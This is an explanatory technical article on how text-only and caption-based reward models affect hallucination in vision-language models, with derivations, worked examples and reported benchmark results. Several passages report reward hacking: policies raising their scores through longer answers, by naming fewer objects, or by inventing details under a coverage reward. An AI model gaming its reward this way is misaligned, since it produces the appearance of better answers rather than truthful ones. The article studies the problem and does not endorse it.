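# Text-only reward models and hallucination in vision-language models

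## Hallucination, rewards and what a reward is allowed to see

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a longer description. Such models sometimes state things that the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to train the model further, giving better answers a higher score, called the reward. For many of these rewards, a program computes the score without the image, using only the answer or the answer and some text that stands in for the image. It is not obvious that such a reward can teach a model to describe images truthfully.

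*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of a dog lying under a yellow umbrella on a beach. A rope runs along the right side, a few people talk or lie in the background, and the sky is clear. The paper reproduces a VLM's description of the photograph, which correctly put a brown dog on the sand under a yellow umbrella. The description also put the dog near the water, though there is no water in the image, and did not mention the rope.

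The water is a hallucination, a statement in the output that the image does not support. The rope is an omission, something visible and relevant that the output leaves out. Early work counted only absent objects as hallucinations, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the term has since widened to any inaccuracy about the image. Papers usually divide hallucinations into three types, as *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) does. An object hallucination introduces something absent. An attribute hallucination gives a visible object a wrong property, such as its colour, number, size or action. A relation hallucination gets the connection between objects wrong, such as putting the dog on top of the umbrella. In "near the water", only the water counts as an error under the rules of *HalLoc* (2025), which locates hallucinations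 word by word, because those rules do not treat a relation to something absent as a separate mistake.

Precision and coverage describe how good a caption is. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that the image supports, and coverage is the share of the image's facts that the caption includes. Suppose the model had written only "A dog lies under a yellow umbrella near the water." Two of the three objects in that sentence are in the photograph, so its precision is 2/3. If the list of facts is dog, umbrella, beach, rope, people and sky, its coverage is 2/6. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two measures over sets of small facts, calls them correctness and completeness, and adds that nobody can observe the full set of facts in an image. Every practical reward therefore needs a substitute for that set, and much of the argument about text-only rewards is about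 what the substitute may be.

Precision is easy to raise by writing less. Without "near the water", the sentence has a precision of 1 and the same coverage as before. "A dog" also has a precision of 1, but a coverage of only 1/6. An empty caption makes no false claims, so *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its precision to zero by rule. How much coverage to give up for precision depends partly on the reader. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted precision or coverage from automatic captions. The paper also introduces CHAIR, which measures the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (CHAIR_i) or the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object (CHAIR_s), judged against annotations of the image. CHAIR_i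 is one minus precision, calculated for objects only.

### From a preference to a trained model

Training a reward model usually starts with a person choosing the better of two answers that a model wrote to the same question about an image. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such preferences for about $3,000. They told the crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to judge by helpfulness only when neither answer had any.

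A reward model learns to predict these choices. It scores the outputs of the policy, which is the model in training. Its builders typically take a language model or a VLM, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a single number. They then fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

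$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *I* is the image, *x* the question, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the other answer. The logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the two answers score equally, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

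The loss has no term for why an answer was preferred, so if the preferred answers happen to be longer, a network can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)$$

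The policy is π, the starting model is π_ref, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

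This objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two captions equal probability and one of them earns one point more. At β = 0.5 the best policy favours that caption by about 7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. Two captions with equal reward keep their starting odds, so a reward that scores a true caption and a false one equally does not shift the odds toward the true one. Training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows which way the reward pushes the model.

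For years the standard algorithm for this kind of training was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs an extra network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need that network. It samples many answers to one prompt and compares them with each other, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Part I* (2025) gives an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four captions of the beach score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes the last caption more likely and the first less likely. If all four score the same, their advantages are all 0 and the rewards provide no training signal.

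Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a trivial difference in reward can affect training as strongly as a large one. If three captions score 0.50, a fourth gets exactly the same advantage at 0.51 as it would at 1.00. *OR Else* (2026) reports that the algorithm also has a bias that can favour longer answers, which a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects. This matters for a VLM because Sun and colleagues observed that wordier answers tend to contain more hallucinations.

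Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the exact solution in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues show that this reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

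What the reward had access to still matters in DPO, but there it depends on what the person or model choosing the preferred response in each pair could see. The policy receives the image during DPO training, but if a language model chose the preferred responses from text, the preferences contain only information that was in the text.

Best-of-N doesn't change any weights. The user samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The method is easy to try, but it can only return an answer that the policy generated. If all N captions wrongly put the dog near the water, the reward model cannot select a correct one.

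### Raising the score without improving the answer

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better, and it can happen even when the reward model receives the image. Sun and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter VLM against such a reward model. The VLM's score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answer quality, but stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 6 for hallucination and informativeness. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the policy having learned to write longer answers rather than more truthful ones.

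Rewarding precision encourages the policy to say less. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model trained on CHAIR alone can improve its score by naming fewer objects, and they replace CHAIR with a score that combines precision and coverage of objects. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same effect when each caption receives a single overall score. Hallucinations fell during training, partly because the captions left more out.

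Rewarding coverage can instead increase hallucination. In Tang and colleagues' plot of training with a reward for captions that answer many questions about the image, the reward kept rising in the later stages while correctness dropped markedly. The captions answered the questions but also made up details that the questions didn't cover. Therefore, neither a fall in hallucinations nor a rise in coverage means much unless the other is also measured.

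### Three meanings of "text-only"

Researchers use "text-only" for three different arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A text-only reward in the strictest sense, or blind reward, depends only on the question and the answer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds one by removing the image from the Bradley-Terry loss above, to test how well wording alone predicts the preferred answer. Such a reward cannot check against the image whether the dog is near the water, but the claim is plausible without it because most beaches have water.

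Other rewards receive no image but do receive text about it. A caption-based reward compares the answer with reference captions or lists of objects. For a question-answering reward, a language model reads only the policy's caption and tries to answer questions about the image, and the reward is the number it gets right. Both rewards can check the policy's output only against the information about the image that the captions, object lists or questions contain. Rohrbach and colleagues found that people often leave objects out when they describe a scene, so a reference caption that doesn't mention water is weak evidence that the image contains none. A question-answering reward also doesn't penalise a caption for inventing water if none of the questions depend on whether water is present.

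The remaining sense of "text-only" concerns training data. The reward model takes the image as input when it scores an answer, but some or all of the preferences it learned from had no images. This approach is attractive because text preferences are abundant, which is why *MSRL* (2026) runs most of its reinforcement learning on them before a smaller stage with images. *Flex-Judge* (2025) trains a judge of multimodal answers using only a small set of written reasoning.

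Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained the same VLM as a reward model on more than ten preference datasets, one at a time. Models trained on two of the text-only sets averaged 69.8 and 71.5 on benchmarks of multimodal judgement, while the model trained on MMPR, a set of two million pairs with images, averaged 64.0. The order reversed on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, where the model must pick the better of two answers and guessing yields about 50%. Four models trained on text-only preferences scored between 57.6% and 62.6%, while the model trained on MMPR scored 95.5% and one trained on RLAIF-V, another set with images, scored 92.4%.

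Some of that gap may come from familiarity with the style of the test pairs rather than better use of the image. Even so, the text-trained models' results seem to show little more than a weak ability to spot hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains elsewhere largely to the safety and mathematics content of the text data. Mixing the two kinds of data seems to do little harm, since their final model, trained on both, scored 92.2% on the hallucination part.

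Blind rewards come first below because they receive no information from the image. Next are caption-based and question-answering rewards, which use a description or a set of questions in place of the image. Image-aware rewards take the image itself, though a model may receive an image and still score mostly the wording. The last group of rewards checks one claim at a time. For example, the correctness reward of Tang and colleagues splits a caption into single statements and has a judge model, given the image, rate how well the image supports each one, so the dog's position near the water gets its own score. Tests of hallucination follow the rewards because some of these tests also rely on text. GPT-4, the original judge for MMHal-Bench, never received the images.

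## Rewards computed from the question and the answer alone

A reward computed from the question and answer alone gives "A dog lies near the water" the same score whether the photograph shows a lake or a car park. This limits what the policy can learn, and the exact solution of the penalized training objective shows by how much.

### The same factor for every image

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives that solution for a policy that receives both an image and a question:

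$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,\exp\!\big(r(I,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here *Z*(*I*,*x*) is the rescaling constant. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective, for any policy π, as

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

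With a blind reward, *r* does not depend on *I*. Dividing the probability of one answer, *a*, by that of another, *b*, cancels *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid I,x)}{\pi^*(b\mid I,x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid I,x)}\;\times\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor doesn't depend on the image, so a text-only reward multiplies the odds between any two answers by the same number for every image.

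Suppose a VLM can answer either "There is a dog" or "There is no dog". It gives the first answer for 90% of images with a dog and for 40% of images without one. A blind reward scores the first answer slightly lower, by 0.14 points. At β = 0.1, this difference cuts the odds of the first answer to a quarter of what they were.

| Answers "There is a dog" | Images with a dog | Images without a dog | Odds ratio |
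|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% (odds 9) | 40% (odds 0.67) | 13.5 |
| After training | 69% (odds 2.25) | 14% (odds 0.17) | 13.5 |

Hallucination falls from 40% to 14%, and omission rises from 10% to 31%. The odds ratio is the odds in the first column divided by the odds in the second, and it measures how strongly the answer depends on whether a dog is there. It stays at 13.5, so the reward lowered the hallucination rate without improving the model's ability to tell images with a dog from images without one. An image-aware reward could have lowered the odds only for images without a dog. Hallucination would still have fallen to 14%, but omission would have stayed at 10%, and the odds ratio would have risen to 54.

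The blind version helps or hurts depending on how common dogs are in the images. If one image in ten contains a dog, the share of wrong answers falls from 37% to 16%. If nine in ten do, it rises from 13% to 29%. A blind reward can correct a model that mentions dogs too readily, but someone has to know about that tendency beforehand.

### Where a real model can depart from this result

The derivation applies to complete answers. It assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the policy comes from what *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* calls a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning it can set the probability of every answer to every image independently. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

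A dog can appear in thousands of captions. The formula fixes how the odds between any two captions change, but not how the odds change between all the captions that mention a dog and all those that don't. Suppose the model has a third answer, "There may be a dog". For images with a dog, it answers "is" 80% of the time, "may be" 10% and "no" 10%. For images without one, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. It therefore mentions a dog for 90% of images with one and 40% of images without one, as before. A blind reward that all but eliminates "may be" changes those figures to 89% and 14%. Hallucination falls as far as in the first example, but omission rises by only one percentage point.

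The reward still contains no information about the images. It helped because the starting model hedged mostly when there was no dog, so the model's wording carried some information from the image. The reward would not help a model that says there is a dog just as confidently when there is none.

Training that stops before the optimum can also do better than the formula, at least for a while. If each image in the two-answer model has its own adjustable log-odds, and training follows the gradient of the expected reward without a penalty, the size of each step is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering "There is a dog". This product starts at 0.09 for images with a dog and 0.24 for images without one, so the odds of that answer at first fall faster for images without a dog, where the model is less certain. When hallucination reaches 14%, omission is at about 23%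 rather than the 31% given by the formula, and the odds ratio has risen to about 20.

This advantage disappears with more training. Without the penalty, the policy earns the highest expected reward by giving the highest-scoring answer to every image, which here means never mentioning a dog. As the policy approaches that point, its answers depend less and less on the image, and the odds ratio, which the penalty would have kept fixed, falls towards 1.

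A network uses the same weights for all images, so an update that raises the reward on one image also changes its answers to others, and these effects are harder to reason about. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, describe one way they could help. They trained VLM agents by reinforcement learning in four environments and used probes to test what information the network's layers contained. Probe accuracy stayed roughly stable in the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, but improved in the language-model layers, which also attended more to the image. Adding a fixed attention bias to the untrained model, without changing its weights, recovered part of the improvement on visual questions.

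A blind reward could conceivably cause a similar shift by accident. However, those agents had to look at their environment to succeed at their tasks, whereas a blind reward does not penalize a policy for using the image less. If an update changes the weight connecting a visible dog to the word "dog", rewarding the word strengthens the connection and penalizing it weakens the connection, whether or not the word was true. There is therefore no general reason to expect shared parameters to help.

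### Hallucinations that the text gives away

Some hallucinations are detectable without the image. Long captions often end in guesses, which would fit Sun and colleagues' observation about wordier answers. Suppose a caption makes six claims that are each 95% likely to be true, then four guesses that are each 50% likely. Its expected precision is 77%. A blind reward that favours stopping after the sixth claim raises expected precision to 95%, but the caption loses two true claims on average.

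A blind reward can also discourage overconfident wording, for example by preferring "the dog may be asleep" to "the dog is asleep". This reduces the number of false statements presented as fact, but it makes true statements more tentative too. Contradictions are also visible in the text. If a caption calls the beach empty and then mentions people talking, at least one of the statements is false, but the text doesn't show which. The beach photograph shows people in the background, so "empty" is the mistake, but deleting the mention of people would make the caption just as consistent as correcting it.

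A blind reward is best suited to claims that no single image could support, such as that the dog has grown since last year. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses a medical version of this problem. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with an earlier one, so a VLM trained on their reports learns to write that the heart size is unchanged even when it has no earlier exam.

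Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 edit comparisons with earlier exams out of about 20,000 radiologists' reports, working only from the text. GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines that meant nothing without the earlier exam. Each DPO pair used the edited report as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Although GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, standard DPO reduced the number of lines referring to earlier exams from 1.34 per report to 0.42. A variant that gave the unedited lines half the weight reduced it to 0.28. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports reduced it only to 1.28, so the model needed the contrast with the rejected version.

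Clinical accuracy hardly changed on RadCliQ-v1, an automatic measure on which lower is better. The starting model scored 1.39, standard DPO 1.34 and the half-weight variant 1.42. Radiologists who read the models' reports for 33 patients' studies found clinically significant errors in 64% of reports from the starting model and from standard DPO, but in 85% of those from the half-weight variant. That difference is uncertain with only 33 studies, but it is a reason not to choose a variant by its hallucination count alone.

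This is expected from the derivation. Lowering the odds of a phrase equally for every image does no harm when the phrase is never justified, because leaving it out is never an omission. The same training did little to reward more accurate judgments of whether the heart is enlarged.

### Training with the images taken away

Researchers have also trained the policy without images and then tested it with them, which shows how much of the improvement requires images during training. This differs from using a blind reward because the preferences or reference answers usually still come from someone who had the image.

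The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, by DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. Without images, DPO's implicit reward depends only on the question and the answer, so it can learn only which wording tends to be preferred for a given question. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images was if anything slightly ahead.

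Ordinary DPO did little to reduce hallucinations, so this result doesn't mean that the blind version removed many. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations only from 58% to 56%, and on a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it raised that share from 57% to 65%. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO may neglect the image even when it is available.

Their remedy adds pairs in which the answer stays the same but the image is either the original or a small crop of it. The policy is trained to give the answer a higher implicit reward with the original. A reward that ignores the image scores both sides equally, so its loss on these pairs stays at 0.69, the same as random guessing. These pairs, together with a term that stops the preferred answers from becoming less likely, reduced Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench to 42%. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark,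 the rate fell from 65% to 38%, but coverage of the objects in the images also fell, from 76% to 67%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

There are more experiments on reasoning, and their results look surprisingly good for training without images. The reward in these experiments checks whether the final answer matches a reference answer. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a gray canvas. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used blank images in one run and randomly mismatched ones in another. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on physics problems with black images. All three papers tested the resulting models with the proper images.

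| Experiment | Test | Gain in points, normal images in training | Gain in points, images replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 3B model | Geometry problems | 23.8 | 12.5 (gray) |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 3B model | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | 5.0 | 2.5 (blank), 2.7 (mismatched) |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 7B model | Same four benchmarks | 2.6 | 2.3 (blank), 3.3 (mismatched) |
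| Xiang and colleagues, 4B model | Physics problems shown entirely as images | 4.4 | 6.6 (black) |

Larger models seem to need the images less. Ye and colleagues' gray canvases recovered 78% of the normal gain in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 52% in the smaller one. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which text-only reasoning problems improved visual reasoning.

The models can improve this way because they still answer some problems correctly without the diagram. Before training, Zhang, Peng and colleagues' 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems when a blank image replaced the diagram. When sensible algebra leads to a correct answer, the reward reinforces that algebra, which remains useful once the diagram is restored. Xiang and colleagues tested how much the improvement depends on the remaining text by deleting increasing amounts of it. The highest gain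 on MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark with diagrams, was about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted and almost zero with all of it deleted.

None of this shows that the models learned to see better. Xiang and colleagues wrote each test problem in several versions, from text only to a single image containing everything. The gap between these two extremes widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after training with black images, whereas better reading of diagrams should have narrowed it. Ye and colleagues tested the skills separately. Training on geometry improved their 3B model's ability to read off a value at a marked position by 14.3 points with real images and 13.8 with gray ones. Its ability to find a named point in a plot improved by a statistically negligible 1.8 points with real images and fell by 2.8 points with gray ones.

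These scores count correct final answers, so they don't settle the effect on hallucination. Zhang, Peng and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct answer through a false description of the image. Their term "hallucination-inductive" refers to training in which the model has to guess at missing information, not to a measured rate of false descriptions afterwards. There is some reason for concern even when training includes the images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found weaker visual grounding in reasoning models after reinforcement learning than in their base model. In two long runs by Ye and colleagues with real images, accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while success at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

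Ye and colleagues then changed the training problems so that they could not be answered from the text alone. They drew pairs of plots with labelled points and asked the same question about both plots in a pair, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one pair, that point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second. After training on such plots, a 7B model's accuracy on more crowded ones rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with gray canvases instead of the plots produced essentially none of this gain. Adding a caption to the plots from which the model could read the answer cut the gain after 30 training steps from 32 percentage points to 12.

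The reward in this experiment did not process images. It compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, which was −1 for one plot and 6 for the other. A reward computed from only the question and the policy's answer would have had to give "6" the same score for both plots.

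## Rewards that compare an answer with captions or object lists

In the plot experiment, the reference answer gave the reward one fact about each image. A caption or a list of objects gives it many more, so a program can also score answers that have no single correct form, such as long descriptions. This kind of reward needs little new labelling because people have already captioned and labelled large collections of images.

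### Supported, contradicted or unmentioned

If *d*(*I*) is the text that describes image *I*, a caption-based reward has the form

$$r(I,x,y) = s\big(d(I),x,y\big)$$

where *s* compares the answer with that text. Two images with the same description give every answer the same reward. Training then multiplies the odds between any two answers by the same factor for both images, so the limit on blind rewards returns within each group of images that share a description. The reward can only treat images differently if their descriptions differ.

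Suppose the VLM from the earlier example, which answers "There is a dog" too readily, is trained with a reward that deducts 0.14 points from that answer whenever an image's captions don't mention a dog. Suppose also that the captions mention the dog in 60% of the images that contain one. At β = 0.1, the odds of the answer fall to a quarter of their original value for images whose captions don't mention a dog and stay the same for the others.

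| Answers "There is a dog" | Images with a dog | Images without a dog | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 13.5 |
| Blind reward | 69% | 14% | 13.5 |
| Caption-based reward | 82% | 14% | 27 |
| Image-aware reward | 90% | 14% | 54 |

The captions give the reward part of the benefit of seeing the image. When they leave out a dog, the policy learns to mention it less, as it would under a blind reward.

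A long answer makes many claims, and the description can support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. Claims that the description doesn't mention cause most of the problems. In the beach photograph that Sun and colleagues used, the VLM was right that the dog was brown and wrong that it was near the water. The human description doesn't give the dog's colour or rule out water, so a program that has only this description can't tell from it which claim is right.

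Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven true and three false, and the captions settle only half of them:

| Comparison with the captions | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 1 |
| Unmentioned | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a model's description of an image makes ten claims, seven true and three false. A strict reward penalizes every claim the captions don't support, which here includes all three false claims and three true ones. If the policy drops all six, its precision rises from 70% to 100%, but it loses three of its seven true claims. The policy therefore learns to write only what an annotator would have mentioned. A lenient reward penalizes only claims that contradict the captions. Here it penalizes one of the three false claims, and dropping that claim raises precision only to 78%.

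A smaller penalty for unmentioned claims doesn't solve the problem, because it still applies equally to the three true claims and the two false ones. A language model acting as judge can estimate which of the five are likely to be true, but it can't check that estimate against the captions, so its score for these claims is little better than a blind reward.

More detailed captions help. If they supported six of the seven true claims and still contradicted one false claim, only one true claim and two false ones would remain unmentioned. The strict reward would then penalize one true claim along with the three false ones. A missing mention is therefore better evidence of hallucination when the description is more complete.

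The same choice arises in measuring hallucination. OpenCHAIR, which extends CHAIR to objects outside a fixed list, uses a language model to label each object in a caption as real, hallucinated or uncertain. The formula given in *AdaIAT* (2026) divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of hallucinated and real objects combined, ignoring uncertain ones. In the example, where the true rate is 30%, this formula would give 1/5, or 20%, if each claim named one object and the model labeled every unmentioned object uncertain. Counting every unsupported object as hallucinated would give 60%.

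Some claims remain uncertain even for someone looking at the image, so a better caption would not settle them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes between objects that are definitely absent and objects whose existence the image cannot confirm, such as the contents of a closed bag.

### Training on similarity to human captions

The first widely used rewards of this kind measured overlap in wording and did not judge claims. CIDEr, a standard caption score, measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with several human captions of the same image, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. In self-critical training, the model samples a caption, and the reward is that caption's CIDEr score minus the score of the caption the model would normally produce.

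Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models trained only to predict the next word of human captions with versions that also received self-critical training. All five self-critical versions had higher CIDEr scores, but three of them also hallucinated objects in a larger share of their captions.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with a hallucinated object, before | After |
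|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

The three models that got worse are the ones with an attention mechanism, which lets a model focus on parts of the image. They had also hallucinated the least beforehand. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and the largest drop in accuracy about objects. FC gained nearly as much in CIDEr but hallucinated slightly less than before, so optimizing CIDEr doesn't always increase hallucination.

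Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalizes hallucinated objects too weakly. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a woman on the phone. One model's caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", scored 0.87, although there was no bench. Another model's caption, which said only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, scored 0.54. CIDEr treats "bench" like any other word missing from the human captions, including the name of an object that is present but that nobody mentioned. If some words in a hallucinated phrase match the human captions, they can even offset the penalty for the rest. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects was only 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the model.

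Part of the increase also depends on how the model chooses its final caption. The results in the table use beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. Without beam search, the CIDEr-trained Att2In hallucinated in 10.8% of its captions, the same rate as the ordinary version with beam search. For that model at least, the extra hallucinations were concentrated in the captions that training had made most probable.

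*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) likewise found that self-critical training on a version of CIDEr improves the standard scores but increases hallucination. It reduced hallucination without changing the reward by giving the captioning model object labels as input along with the image. This method requires labels both during training and when the model is in use.

### Asking a language model to compare the texts

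Text entailment can distinguish a contradiction from a missing mention, which word overlap cannot do. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, the same three verdicts as in the ten-claim example. A reward based on entailment can count "a dog rests in the shade of a parasol" as agreeing with a caption about a dog under an umbrella, even though the two share few words. It still has to assign a score to claims that the captions don't mention.

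In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) introduced MOCHa, a reinforcement learning method whose reward doesn't rely on a fixed object list. The reward combines objectives to address what they call the trade-off between fidelity and adequacy, which correspond roughly to precision and coverage. They report improvements for a wide range of captioning models on existing measures and on OpenCHAIR, which they introduced in the same paper. A reward without a fixed list can in principle penalize a hallucinated rope, which is not among the 80 object categories that CHAIR normally uses.

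A general-purpose language model can also do the comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) used one to train a model that answers questions about videos. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote a detailed caption of each video from ten evenly spaced frames. ChatGPT then wrote questions and reference answers from the captions.

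The video model wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT rated every answer from 1 to 5, using the question, the reference answer and the caption but none of the frames. For each question, Zhang and colleagues paired an answer rated 3 or higher with one rated below 3, and discarded questions that didn't have both. They then trained the model by DPO on the resulting pairs, roughly 17,000 in all. The ratings cost less than $20, whereas Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for human preferences.

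As a check on ChatGPT's ratings, GPT-4V scored pairs of answers about 490 videos using the frames themselves. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.47. Excluding ties, they agreed on the better answer in just over 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT's scores averaged 2.9, against 3.5 for GPT-4V. ChatGPT may have scored lower because it treated details missing from the text as errors, or the two models may use the scale differently.

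This is moderate agreement under fairly favourable conditions. ChatGPT had written the questions from the captions, so the captions usually contained the relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs in which ChatGPT already preferred one answer. GPT-4V is an imperfect standard because it wrote the captions. If it misread a frame the same way when captioning and when judging, the two judges would agree on the mistake.

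Average accuracy on three sets of video questions rose from 62.7% to 70.8% after training. This large gain is weak evidence that hallucination decreased, because ChatGPT also graded these answers by comparing them with one-word references, which Zhang and colleagues say make hallucinations hard to detect. They therefore built a new test with longer answers. ChatGPT grades this test with the help of GPT-4V captions, as it did for the training reward, so the test also misses any error that the reward missed because of the captions.

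### Captions for a reward model that also sees the image

Sun and colleagues combined images and text in a method called factually augmented reinforcement learning from human feedback (Fact-RLHF). Their reward model takes the image, the question and the answer, as an ordinary multimodal reward model does, along with five human captions of the image. For one set of multiple-choice questions, it receives written explanations of the correct answer instead of captions. It was trained on the same human preferences as the ordinary reward model, and it received the additional text during both training and scoring.

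Sun and colleagues added the captions to counter the reward hacking described earlier. The ordinary reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers, and they expected captions to expose at least the obvious ones. Several captions cover more of the image than one does. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the rope, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five captions mentions it. People tend to overlook the same things, so the real gain is probably smaller. For details that none of the captions mention, the reward model still has the image, which helps only if the model uses it.

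Both runs below used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. MMBench is a general multiple-choice test, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | Fact-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
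| MMBench | 52.1 | 48.9 | 51.4 |

Sun and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that their method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs". The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination was 67% before reinforcement learning and 68% after Fact-RLHF. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, the share was 55% before and 57% after, while the benchmark score rose from 2.43 to 2.53. The score can rise even if hallucinations don't become less frequent, because the judge also gives credit for informative answers. Sun and colleagues don't report the hallucination rate for ordinary RLHF, so Fact-RLHF may still have had a lower rate than ordinary RLHF.

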